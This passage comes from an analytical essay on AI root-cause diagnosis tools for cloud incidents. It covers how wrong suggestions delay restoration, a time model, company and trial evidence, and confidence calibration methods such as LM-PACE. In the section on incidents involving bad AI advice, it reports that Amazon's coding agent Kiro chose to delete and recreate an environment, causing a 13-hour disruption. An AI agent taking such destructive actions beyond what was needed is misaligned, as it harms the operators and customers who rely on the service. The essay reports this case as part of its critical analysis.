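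Suggestions can mislead an engineer no more often than they are wrong. The engineer's risk of being misled in an incident is the share of suggestions that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong ones the engineer follows. The best predictor that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2023 was wrong 56.6% of the time, so an engineer who followed one in five of its errors would have been misled in about 11% of incidents. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong on about 11% of the incidents in the test by Bi and colleagues, so even an engineer who followed all its suggestions would be misled no more often. Real incidents are messier than those in either test, but an improvement this large outweighs any loss of vigilance.

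A small improvement in a model's accuracy may not reduce how often engineers are misled. If the error rate falls from 20% to 15% but engineers follow 70% of the wrong suggestions instead of 50%, they are misled in 10.5% of incidents instead of 10%. A model upgrade could have this effect, and a company that tracked only the model's accuracy would not notice.

Engineers also get little practice in catching rare errors. The 232 tickets in D'Antonio and Xie's study averaged 29 per engineer over four months. If one suggestion in nine were wrong, each engineer would see about three wrong ones, and might never learn that some of them were wrong. Three errors are too few to show an engineer which kinds of failure the agent handles badly, such as the slowdowns that GPT-5 failed to diagnose on the ticket site in *Cloud-OpsBench*.

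## What a wrong suggestion does to restoration time

An engineer who rejects a wrong suggestion loses only the minutes spent checking it, but one who believes it can lose much more time, because every action based on it postpones the real repair. *AI Root Cause Analysis* (2026), a buyer's guide from the incident software company incident.io, gives an example. A database migration starts at 2:00 p.m., locking some tables and slowing a service. At 2:03, a daily job that clears a cache briefly drives up processor use. An AI that relies on timing might identify the cache job as the cause.

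### How the delay builds up

Suppose the on-call engineer receives that diagnosis and checks it. The processor graph shows a spike at 2:03, so the first check supports the suggestion. To refute it, the engineer has to think of checking something the suggestion doesn't mention, such as whether the same job ran yesterday without slowing anything down. According to the guide, ruling out a false lead like this takes ten minutes, during which customers are still affected. If the AI had suggested nothing, the engineer would have continued the normal investigation without losing that time. *Diviner*, which describes a diagnosis system that Meta uses in production, draws the same contrast between an unresolved result and a plausible but unsupported one.

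If the engineer accepts the diagnosis, they try a fix, perhaps stopping the job or adding processors. They then have to wait for any new machines to start and for the graphs to show a change. If the migration finishes by itself in the meantime, the service speeds up and the engineer credits the fix, but the slowdown returns with the next migration.

If the service stays slow, the engineer may call the team that owns the cache. A suggestion that names a component also points to a team, which may be the wrong one. Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) report in *Scouts* that misrouting can make diagnosis take ten times as long. They describe programs, one for each team, that determine whether an incident belongs to that team. The program for a physical network team shortened the time to mitigation for 65% of the misrouted incidents in their data. Their figures predate AI suggestions, but a wrong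 suggestion could plausibly misroute an incident too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* attributes the accurate routing of automatic alerts partly to ticket titles that contain the name of the service at fault, so a wrong name in the title would make misrouting more likely.

A wrong suggestion can also spread to new responders, because an AI diagnosis in the incident channel may be the first thing they read. Palcuie expects newcomers to accept Claude's mistaken diagnosis of a server shortage immediately. If four people join the incident and all investigate the cache job, nobody is looking at the migration. Engineers at Grafana Labs avoided this in their incident because they followed their own ideas while the AI ran in the background.

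Finally, a useless fix can destroy evidence. Restarting the database releases the locks, but it may also erase the list of which process held them. After several such changes, the engineer is diagnosing the effects of the attempted repairs along with the original fault. Even diagnostic tools can add symptoms. Prince recounts that during Cloudflare's outage, the company's debugging systems automatically attached extra information to so many uncaught errors that the work used a great deal of processing power and slowed responses across the network.

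### A model of the expected time

A simple model shows when suggestions save time on average despite these delays. It uses five quantities:

- D is the time the engineer needs to diagnose the incident unaided.
- v is the time needed to check a suggestion.
- p is the chance that the suggestion is right.
- c is the chance that the engineer catches a wrong suggestion when checking it.
- w is the extra time lost if the engineer does not catch it.

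Assume that the engineer always accepts a correct suggestion after checking it. The expected time to reach the right cause is then

v + (1 − p)(D + (1 − c)w)

The engineer always spends v on checking. If the suggestion is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, the engineer still has to diagnose the incident unaided, which takes D. If the check also misses the error, the engineer loses another w on useless fixes and calls.

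The numbers below are illustrative. They assume that unaided diagnosis takes 60 minutes, that checking takes 10, and that an uncaught error wastes 60.

| Chance the suggestion is right (p) | Chance of catching an error (c) | Average time (minutes) | Compared with 60 minutes unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.3 | 68 | 8 slower |
| 0.43 | 0.8 | 51 | 9 faster |
| 0.80 | 0.3 | 30 | 30 faster |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 24 | 36 faster |

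The first value of p is close to the accuracy of the best predictor Zhang and colleagues used in 2023. With a tool like that, engineers would save time only if they caught more than about 54% of its errors. Engineers who catch 30% of errors need a tool that is right at least 51% of the time to save time. Both sides of the argument about these tools can therefore be correct, because tools differ in accuracy and engineers differ in how many errors they catch.

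But an average can improve while some outages get much worse. If the tool is right 80% of the time and engineers catch 30% of its errors, they find the cause after 10 minutes in 80 of 100 incidents. In 6, they reject a wrong suggestion and find the cause after 70 minutes. In the other 14, they believe a wrong suggestion and take 130 minutes, more than twice as long as with no tool. Those 14 incidents account for about 60% of total diagnosis time.

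The model ignores the fact that engineers sometimes reject correct suggestions. If they rejected one in ten, the average in the third row would rise by about 5 minutes. The model also leaves out the time spent waiting for the agent, which adds to restoration time if the engineer does nothing else in the meantime. *Diviner* takes a median of about 15 minutes to reach a final conclusion, and more than 24 minutes in 5% of investigations. On familiar failures, an experienced engineer may find the cause before the agent does.

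The largest simplification is that one person does everything in sequence. If a second engineer investigates independently while the first checks the suggestion, a wrong suggestion might not delay the diagnosis. But if a useless fix destroys evidence, the unaided diagnosis that follows may take longer than 60 minutes.

### Cloudflare's suspected attack

People also make believable wrong diagnoses, as Cloudflare's engineers did during its November 2025 outage. They suspected a denial-of-service attack because the network kept recovering briefly and the status page happened to fail at the same time. Someone in the incident chat worried that the recent series of large attacks known as Aisuru was continuing. As in many wrong AI suggestions, the observations were correct and a familiar cause seemed to explain them.

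According to Prince's published timeline, the team spent 93 minutes, from 11:32 to 13:05, on errors in the Workers KV data store. The measures it tried there could not have repaired a bad configuration file. Customers were affected for 5 hours and 38 minutes. The team became confident of the trigger after 2 hours and 9 minutes and needed about another three and a half hours to repair and restart everything.

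The false leads therefore caused a delay of at most about two hours, and probably less, because even a direct investigation would have taken some time. Prince does not say how long anyone worked on the attack theory. An earlier diagnosis would have made the recovery earlier, but the engineers would still have had to restart services and deal with the backlog of logins that, even after the good file was in place, overwhelmed the customer dashboard until about 15:30.

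ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, saw from outside that network connections still worked but servers were failing to process requests and returning errors. This made an attack that floods the network less likely, but it did not rule out an attack, because overloaded servers can return the same errors.

The outage also shows why confirming a fix can be slow. A new configuration file appeared every five minutes. If each had an even chance of being good, then one time in eight, three good files in a row would have kept the network healthy for fifteen minutes by luck. An engineer would have had to wait longer than that to be sure a fix had worked.

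### What companies report

Nearly all published figures show time savings, and most come from companies that build or sell the tool. Microsoft's is the most dramatic. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reports that the Azure App Service team cut its average time to mitigation from 40.5 hours to 3 minutes. Better diagnosis can't easily explain an 810-fold improvement. It more likely came from automating work that used to wait for a person, such as the requests for more quota that one engineer quoted in the article used to handle by hand.

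The same article reports that the agent handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously in nine months and saved more than 50,000 developer hours, or about 86 minutes per incident if all the savings came from those incidents. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that by August the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents and resolved up to half of them without human intervention. Incidents resolved this way provide little evidence about wrong suggestions because no engineer had to judge one, though they may be a real gain for on-call engineers, who don't have to wake up for them.

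Grafana Labs reports that in one incident its AI found a root cause in 8 minutes, while its on-call engineers took 28. The engineers did not use the AI's answer, so it did not shorten the outage. Traversal's *The State of AI in Incident Response in 2026* puts the average time to an accurate root cause at under 5 minutes for the company's large customers. It also warns that speed is the easiest measure to game, and that a tool can save minutes on a summary and still mislead an engineer.

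The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with on-call engineers, a tool called Nissist reduced time to mitigation by about 99% for simple incidents and 95% for hard ones. These savings are among the largest, but Nissist works from troubleshooting guides, so they suggest how fast engineers can be when somebody has already written down the right procedure. Wrong suggestions matter most for faults that have no guide.

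Meta's evidence is more useful because it comes from several thousand real incidents. Among teams that had written their own diagnostic instructions for the system, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter in incidents where engineers used *Diviner* (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%). For teams without such instructions, the reduction was between 0 and 10%. A company that switches on an agent without writing instructions should therefore probably expect the smaller reduction, which is close to the 10% that Google reported for its alert feature.

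Even the reported 52% saving is larger than the model above allows. *Diviner* named the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Meta scored, and in the model, a tool with that accuracy can reduce average diagnosis time by at most 45%, even if checking takes no time and exposes every error. The 52% also covers the whole time to mitigation, not just diagnosis. Incomplete answers probably account for some of the difference, because the system gave a useful direction in 60% of cases. Another reason may be that *Diviner* helps most in long incidents.

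The rest could come from differences between the incidents. Meta did not assign the tool at random, and *Diviner* acknowledges that incident mix, staffing and monitoring may also have differed. Engineering effort before mitigation fell by only about 15%. One might expect a larger drop if the tool had removed half of the diagnostic work, though a tool can also save time by working in parallel with people.

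### Controlled comparisons

The closest controlled comparisons come from related jobs. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) matched 89 organizations whose security teams adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot, which summarizes incidents and suggests responses, with 88 similar organizations that did not adopt it. To remove trends that affect both groups equally, it compared how resolution times changed in each group across 95,522 security incidents.

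In the third month after adoption, the adopters' resolution times were about 30% lower than expected from the comparison group (p = 0.049). There was no significant difference in the first two months. Organizations may need time to learn to use the tool, but they may also have hired analysts or bought other software when they adopted it. Bono and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, add that the organizations most likely to benefit are the most likely to buy it.

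The analysis covered only incidents resolved within 12 hours, to exclude delays from shift changes and new priorities. That limit is the main weakness for the question of wrong suggestions, because it would also exclude an incident in which analysts followed a false lead for a day, making the tool look better. When the researchers raised the limit to two days, the estimate was about 32% and slightly less certain (p = 0.064), so there is no sign that long incidents reverse the result, though the analysis still excluded those longer than two days.

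Bono and Xu also ran a randomized experiment, so its results don't depend on who chose to adopt the tool. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), half of the administrators received Copilot for a set of tasks. They finished about 30% faster and were about 35% more accurate than those without it. This is good evidence that AI help can save skilled technical workers time, even counting the time they spend checking it. It is weaker evidence about outages, because a mistake on a set task doesn't require waiting for a failed repair or calling in another team. Both figures also average over tasks where Copilot was right and tasks where it was wrong.

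So AI help probably saves time on average, at least where a company has prepared the tool well. None of these comparisons measures how much longer an incident lasts when the engineer believes a wrong suggestion.

### Incidents that involved bad AI advice

No published incident review seems to attribute a slow recovery to a wrong AI diagnosis. The nearest public case is from Amazon's retail site. In March 2026, Amazon acknowledged that one of several recent outages involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The advice contributed to the outage rather than delaying its diagnosis, but relying on an outdated document is a familiar kind of error.

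Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let a user's error spread too far. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before a staff meeting to discuss it. Amazon disputes much of that reporting.

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate an environment, causing a 13-hour disruption, according to Landymore's *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, which draws on the Financial Times. One employee said that in two outages, engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon attributed both outages to user error and said the December one affected a single service in parts of China. If the employee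 is right, a wrong repair can start a second incident, so w in the model can be far more than an hour.

The lack of documented delays is only weak evidence that they are rare. Public reviews mostly cover what broke and how the company repaired it, and companies have little reason to record who or what proposed each discarded theory. Cloudflare's review mentions its false lead, but the time lost can't be calculated from it.

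### Why average restoration time is a noisy measure

A company may not be able to measure an AI tool's effect by comparing average restoration times before and after introducing it. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, Davidovič used statistical analysis and repeated random simulation to test whether such averages can detect improvements. He concluded that they are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

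Most incidents are fairly short and a few are very long, so one bad outage can outweigh many small improvements. A company may also have little data. The three companies in Davidovič's report had 173, 103 and 609 incidents in 2019, according to conference slides published by USENIX.

For a rough estimate, suppose that a company uses an AI tool in half of its 103 incidents, and that the standard deviation of incident durations is twice their average. If the tool reduces the average duration by 10%, the incidents with the tool will still have a longer average duration than those without it about 40% of the time. The company would need about 5,700 incidents in each group to detect that reduction reliably, or about 160 in each group to detect a 50% reduction.

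*Measuring Incident Duration* argues that companies should not abandon such measurements altogether, but should ask how many incidents they need to detect an effect. That seems right, but most companies have too few. Google or Meta can detect a modest effect by pooling thousands of incidents. A smaller company could lose several minutes per incident to wrong suggestions for years without seeing it in its average incident duration.

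Medians and logarithms reduce the noise by giving less weight to the longest incidents, but wrong suggestions do the most harm in those incidents. In the example with 100 incidents, the median restoration time falls from 60 minutes to 10, even though 14 incidents take 130 minutes. A company that tracked only the median would judge the tool very successful and miss those 14 incidents.

The mix of incidents can also shift. If an agent resolves the routine ones alone, average restoration time falls across all incidents but rises across those that still reach an engineer. Over a longer period, engineers may also lose skill, as Reed warned. Kalache (2026), a former LinkedIn reliability engineer, shares this worry in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, even though he likes these tools. Less practised engineers would take longer to diagnose incidents unaided, which means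 a larger D in the model. If unaided diagnosis took 90 minutes instead of 60, the average in the third row would still look healthy, rising only from 30 minutes to 36, but an uncaught error would take 160 minutes instead of 130.

### Whether a quick rollback makes a wrong guess cheap

An engineer may not need to check the AI's diagnosis before acting on it. If the AI blames a release, the engineer can undo it and see whether the errors stop. If this takes r minutes, an unaided diagnosis takes D minutes, and the suggestion is right with probability p, then trying the rollback first takes r + (1 − p)D minutes on average. That saves time whenever p is greater than r/D. When diagnosis takes 60 minutes, the suggestion has to be right more than one time in twelve if the rollback takes five minutes, and more than half the time if it takes 30.

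This argument is strong for routine failures, and it explains how a mediocre tool can still be useful. It depends on rollbacks being easy, which Palcuie calls a "big if", and on there being few candidate changes. He works with many small services that change all the time, and Claude might find three changes that could have caused an incident. An engineer who undoes them one at a time, at ten minutes each, may take half an hour to reach the right one.

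The latest change before an incident is not always its cause. *AI Root Cause Analysis* lists a bias towards recent changes among the common failures of AI tools, and gives the example of a tool that attributes an incident to a styling update made two minutes before the alert. The real cause was a timeout introduced three days earlier, which appeared only under heavy load. In Microsoft's outage of November 2026, a later change likewise exposed an earlier fault, according to IBTimes UK's *Senior Engineer Cites Reported 15-Hour Microsoft Outage to Argue AI Cannot Replace* (2026). Microsoft said the outage had nothing to do with AI agents, and the 15 hours in the headline come from an anonymous Reddit post. Undoing the later change might have relieved the symptoms, but the earlier fault would have remained.

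In Meta's records, engineers could end some incidents by reverting a change or moving traffic, but others required them to repair data, retrain a model or check several services. *Diviner* reports that the median time to mitigation differed more than tenfold between and within types of cause. A wrong guess about a slower incident wastes a lot of time because each attempted repair takes so long.

A rollback that doesn't stop the errors is also ambiguous. The release may not be a cause, or it may be one of two active causes. *Diviner* therefore treats this result only as evidence against the release being the sole cause. An engineer who rules out the release entirely could miss one of the two causes.

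A partly successful fix can also make a wrong cause look right. When Cloudflare's engineers moved Workers KV and Access back to an older version of the proxy, errors fell, which might have suggested that the newer version was at fault. The older version had the same problem with the configuration file, but it let requests through and gave every visitor a bot score of zero. As a result, customers who used those scores to block bots turned away real people.

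## Whether a confidence score can warn the engineer

A reliable warning would help most when repairs are slow. In the earlier case, a rollback takes 30 minutes and unaided diagnosis takes 60. Engineers in that case should ignore the best predictor in the 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues, because it was right less than half the time. But if they could use a score to pick out a group of suggestions that were right 86% of the time, trying those first would take about 38 minutes on average instead of 60.

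Zhang and colleagues tried to build such a score. Their method, LM-PACE, needs only the text of the proposed cause from the diagnostic model.

### How LM-PACE scores a suggestion

LM-PACE first searches for similar past incidents. A language model turns each incident description into a list of numbers, and a program compares two descriptions by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher total means the descriptions are more alike. The program collects the closest matches, with the causes that engineers recorded for them, until they fill 3,896 tokens, which is about 15 incidents on average.

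GPT-4 then assesses whether these past incidents contain enough information to work out what caused the new one. The question doesn't include the proposed cause. GPT-4 writes several short analyses and answers yes or no several times after each. The first score is the share of yes answers, so 14 yes answers out of 20 would give a score of 0.7.

For the second score, GPT-4 reads the proposed cause alongside the same past incidents. It assesses whether the proposal contains false information, fits the evidence from those incidents, and is detailed enough to direct an engineer. It then rates the proposal on a numerical scale, again several times, and the program averages the ratings.

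Neither score is a probability. GPT-4 might give high ratings to causes that are right only 30% of the time. The last step therefore uses incidents with known causes to choose how to combine the two scores and divide the results into bands, so that each band's confidence is as close as possible to the share of correct causes in it.

The first score matters because GPT-4's ratings are least reliable when it has little evidence. When the first score was low, GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones. The firmware suggestion shows how a wrong cause could be overrated. If no past incident resembled the processor-group bug, a rater could judge the suggestion only by whether old firmware sounded plausible, which it did.

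### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts suggestions into bins by their stated confidence. For each bin, the researcher takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of suggestions that were right, then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = sum over all bins of (suggestions in the bin ÷ all suggestions) × |share right − average confidence|

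Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions. It gives 40 of them 90% confidence, and 30 of those (75%) are right, a gap of 0.15. It gives the other 60 30% confidence, and 21 of those (35%) are right, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero for a perfectly calibrated tool, is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that changing the number or width of the bins can change which method ranks first.

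Zhang and colleagues used 98,308 past incidents for retrieval, 2,000 for fitting the bands and 3,000 for testing. The paper states a total of 121,308, which is 18,000 more than these three sets contain. The conference version, *LM-PACE* (2024), identifies the source of the incidents as Microsoft. The test covered five predictors:

| Predictor | Past incidents it received | Causes correct | ECE, rating alone with uniform bins | ECE, full method |
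|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8,000 tokens | 43.4% | 0.261 | 0.082 |
| Text-DaVinci-003 | 3,896 tokens | 30.5% | 0.395 | 0.072 |
| Text-DaVinci-003 | Three | 25.6% | 0.459 | 0.081 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Three | 23.7% | 0.327 | 0.084 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3,896 tokens | 22.3% | 0.355 | 0.053 |

Both additions to the plain rating reduced the error. For the GPT-4 predictor, it fell from 0.261 to 0.157 with fitting the bands alone, to 0.118 with adding the first score alone, and to 0.082 with both.

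People also checked the GPT-4 suggestions in the method's top confidence band, 80% to 100%. They graded each suggestion's similarity to the recorded cause on a five-point scale, and at least three of them had to agree on the grade. They gave 86% of the suggestions one of the top two grades, "clearly similar" or "very similar and highly relevant".

### Calibrated and still useless

A confidence score can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without separating right suggestions from wrong ones. Suppose that 80 of a tool's 100 suggestions are right, and that the tool rates each one 80% likely. Its ECE is zero, but the scores don't help the engineer pick out the 20 wrong suggestions.

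Now suppose another tool, with the same 80 right answers, rates 50 suggestions 98% likely and the other half 62% likely. It is right on 49 in the first group and 31 in the second. Its ECE is also zero, but the lower group contains 19 of the 20 wrong suggestions. An engineer could act on the higher group and check only the lower one.

Lin and colleagues describe two other measures that can distinguish these tools. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and an AUROC of 1 means every right answer scored higher than every wrong one. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

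| Measure | Every suggestion rated 80% | Half rated 98%, half 62% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.13 |

LM-PACE's headline result is that it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) for the GPT-4 predictor from 0.261 to 0.082. The confidence scores became better probabilities, but they could have done so without becoming any more useful to an engineer. The predictor was right about 43% of the time, so writing "43%" on every suggestion would have given an ECE close to zero without helping anyone tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones. The lowest ECE in the paper, 0.053, belongs to the predictor that was wrong most often.

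The human check is better evidence that the score is useful. If 86% of top-band suggestions were right when only 43.4% were right overall, the score did separate right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, though the comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different grading methods. At those rates, the top band could hold at most about half of all suggestions, and the engineer would still need to diagnose the other incidents unaided.

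A confidence score can be accurate on average and still hide predictable failures. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that rates every answer 80% likely and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. In cloud diagnosis, the errors might all involve slowdowns, a kind of fault GPT-5 never solved on the ticket site in *Cloud-OpsBench*. An engineer facing a slowdown would then see "80%" on a suggestion that was almost certainly wrong.

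### Weak points in the LM-PACE results

GPT-4 graded the proposed causes in the main test by comparing each with the recorded cause and rating their similarity from 1 to 3. Zhang and colleagues averaged 512 ratings per suggestion and counted an average of at least 2.3 as correct, a threshold chosen because it agreed best with human annotations on a separate set. Besides grading the causes, GPT-4 wrote some of them and estimated the confidence in them. If it favours a certain kind of wrong explanation, that could affect all three steps and make the confidence scores look better than they are.

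Similarity to the recorded cause is also an imperfect test of a diagnosis. Tran and colleagues criticize word counts for rewarding suggestions that restate a symptom. GPT-4's ratings are less crude, but the 2023 paper's example of a high-confidence success shows a similar weakness. The recorded cause was that physical machines with ARM64 processors sometimes lose their heartbeat (the regular signal that a machine is running) on reboot or receive a bad update. The suggestion was nearly identical, and neither text explains why the heartbeat stops.

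That example looks like a recurring problem, the kind the method should handle best. Zhang and colleagues write that when an issue recurs, the estimator can verify the cause directly against the old record. For a new kind of failure, it can usefully do no more than return a low score. But even at 86% confidence, a 30-minute fix is not worth trying first if an engineer needs only 20 minutes to recognize a recurring problem unaided.

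No on-call engineers in the study received the scores during an incident, so it is unknown whether the scores would change what engineers do or shorten restoration time. The scores could also do harm. Zhang and colleagues note that engineers are more inclined to trust a high-confidence prediction, so an error there has serious consequences. About one in seven suggestions in the top confidence band did not closely match the true cause.

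### Asking newer models how sure they are

Having the diagnostic model output its own confidence score takes much less compute. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) tried this in a prototype Kubernetes investigation agent, but dropped the score because it was uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same incident. The final version of the agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The most detailed figures come from a neighbouring field, the diagnosis of failed Wi-Fi connections. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnose these failures from recordings of network traffic. The model gave a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 71% of its diagnoses, whether the case was easy or hard. Its confidence scores were barely better than chance at identifying the diagnoses that needed human review (AUROC 0.57).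 An engineer who saw 95% on most suggestions would soon start ignoring the number.

Tests on general questions are equally discouraging. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) examined 17,420 judgements that 13 models made about their own answers to mathematics, common-sense and factual questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence was only 0.005 higher for right judgements than for wrong ones. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, the model was more confident on average when it was wrong.

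Confidence scores may mislead partly because a model favours text it has just written. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that some wrong answers received a confidence near zero when they appeared to come from a user, but up to 60% when they appeared to come from the model itself. A company could perhaps get less inflated scores by presenting the suggested cause to a model as someone else's proposal. LM-PACE does something similar by scoring causes in a separate step, but no one seems to have measured how much that matters for incidents.

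An investigation agent's confidence is harder to judge because its diagnosis depends on many steps. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying the agent's confidence ratings for each step does not reliably give the chance that the whole investigation succeeds, even when every rating is perfectly calibrated. For example, if two steps each succeed half the time, the multiplied confidence is 25%. But the investigation works half the time if both steps depend on the same fact and so succeed together, and it never works if one step succeeds only when the other fails. In their experiments with four models, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

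No published study seems to have tested the stated confidence of the strongest models of late 2026 on cloud incidents. Evidence from slightly older models and similar tasks suggests that engineers should not rely on stated confidence to tell right causes from wrong ones. The models have become much more accurate since 2023, but there is no comparable sign that they have become better at detecting their own errors.

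### Scores based on evidence or agreement

Senja and colleagues replaced the model's stated confidence with a label set by a fixed rule. The label depends on the share of the agent's data queries that succeeded and on how many other sources, such as runbooks and similar past incidents, contributed. A diagnosis earns "Very High" if every query succeeded and at least two other sources contributed.

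The agent named the right cause in all ten test incidents, so the test can't show whether the label would expose a wrong one. On a finer scale, reviewers judged two of the ten diagnoses only partly correct, yet both earned "Very High" under the published rule. Three others earned only "High" because some queries had failed, and reviewers judged all three fully correct. Ten incidents are far too few to conclude that the label is misleading, but the result illustrates a problem with it, since a query can succeed and still return nothing about the real cause.

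One engineer described a real incident of this kind, in which the agent correctly reported that a job had failed because it could not download its software image. The underlying cause was a cleanup policy that had deleted the image. The agent had no access to the AWS system where the policy was visible, and nothing in its report indicated that this information was missing.

The most direct evidence on how engineers react to a confidence label comes from Senja and colleagues, who also interviewed six on-call engineers. Two found the label useful. Three either ignored it under stress or thought it harmful, and one of these feared that a high label early in an incident would steer the whole team the wrong way. The label measured how complete the evidence was, but the engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct. Several proposed that missing evidence could lower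 the label but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports.

Another common signal is agreement, since a cause seems more credible if a model gives it in several independent attempts. Henry and colleagues combined agreement between runs, agreement between two different models and the validity of the cited evidence into one score. This score varied more than Sonnet's stated confidence but predicted correctness no better, with an AUROC of 0.55 for a panel of nine draft diagnoses. The drafts often gave the same wrong verdict.

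Agreement between runs may be even less informative for stronger models. In the test by Bi and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong on about 11% of the incidents, but its result varied between runs on only 7% to 8%. Roughly half or more of its errors were therefore on incidents it got wrong every time. If it also named the same wrong component each time, comparing the runs would not reveal the error.

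### Self-checking

Some newer systems check possible causes before showing them. In *Hypothesize-Then-Verify* (2026), a small model lists possible causes, a separate verifier assesses each one, and a larger language model combines the assessments into a report. Such a system could remove wrong suggestions instead of just labelling them.

But detecting an error is different from correcting it. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) shows this with a small language model that played a household text game and solved arithmetic problems. A checker reworded each question and counted how often the model repeated its answer. This score ranked right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990. Yet the system made more than four times as many model calls without changing any final outcome.

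A checker improves accuracy by the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. If it flags all 20 wrong suggestions in a set of 100 but replaces each with another wrong one, accuracy stays the same. The flags would still be useful to an on-call engineer as warnings, so Sethi's result is stronger evidence against automatic correction than against confidence scores.

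Correction can work when the checker goes back to the evidence. Henry and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, compare the nine drafts with the recorded traffic. The share of diagnoses with errors fell from 25% to 4%. An engineer would probably see less improvement during an outage, because Opus also read a human expert's notes on each case, and the reference answers came from a similar process.

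A checker can also look for bad reasoning. Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 search finished investigations for signs of it, such as anchoring. The same check could run before a suggestion reaches the engineer, if the diagnostic model's reasoning is available and the check takes less time than it saves.

### Declining to name a cause

Abstention means giving no answer when the evidence is too weak. The simplest method is to withhold suggestions whose confidence score falls below a threshold, as Meta did with lists of suspect code changes. In the earlier example with two confidence levels, a tool that showed only suggestions rated above 90% would show nothing in half of the incidents and be wrong in 2% of the rest. With the uniform 80% score, it could only show every suggestion or none.

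Models can also decline to answer on their own, but they have generally been poor at this. *EARS* (2026) reports that on *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test with many kinds of unanswerable questions, even strong reasoning models frequently answered when they should have abstained. In a typical Wi-Fi case from Henry and colleagues, the recording stopped partway through the exchange in which a device proves that it knows the password. A human expert called the recording inconclusive, but Sonnet treated the missing messages as a rejection and blamed a wrong password.

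The best models are now good at recognizing when no code change caused an incident. This was true of eight of Edge Delta's 36 incidents, where the right answer to which change was to blame was "none". The causes included an expired security certificate, a surge of shoppers during a sale and an outage at an outside payment provider. The testers surrounded these incidents with harmless code changes, some of which looked suspicious. Fifteen of the 34 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were right in every attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in only 29% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 25%, so a company that uses a small model to save money may see many more changes wrongly blamed.

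These incidents did have causes, however, and the telemetry contained evidence of them. Answering "none" for these incidents means recognizing that the fault is outside the code, which is easier than recognizing that the evidence is insufficient. The instructions also allowed "none" as an answer.

Giving an agent an explicit way to report that nothing is wrong seems to help. In *Causely* (2026), a company that sells software for tracing causes asked OpenAI's Codex for the root cause of an incident that did not exist. Codex found connection errors in the checkout service's logs and blamed the restart of another service 74 minutes earlier. When the company's software supplied the result "no active root cause", the agent had a concrete basis for concluding that nothing was wrong. The company has an interest in this finding, but any team could easily try the fix.

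Too much abstention is also a problem. All 104 Wi-Fi cases that Henry and colleagues used contained a real fault. A single attempt by Sonnet confirmed the fault in 81 of them and answered "insufficient evidence" in 4. Taking the majority vote of the nine drafts reduced the number of confirmed faults to 30 and raised the number of "insufficient evidence" answers to 26. In another 26 cases, the majority answer was "no issue found", which could lead an engineer to stop looking.

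## Whether showing evidence or changing the AI's role helps

Engineers can use a confidence score to decide which suggestions to check, but they still have to check them. Most tools add an explanation to make checking easier. This helps an engineer catch a wrong suggestion if checking the explanation is much faster than a fresh diagnosis, say five minutes instead of an hour. When checking takes nearly as long as diagnosing, many engineers will skip it, and the explanation will only make the suggestion more persuasive.

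Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compared 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice, to see whether people and AI together did better than either alone. In 24 cases the explanation gave people no real way to check the answer, often because it only highlighted the words or features that had influenced the AI. None of those explanations clearly helped, since the pair beat both the person and the AI alone in only three cases, and in those it also did so without the explanation. In the other five cases people could check the answer, and the pair always did better than either alone. The split is almost too neat, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, so the finding is better treated as a hypothesis than as proof.

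### Mazes and linked sources

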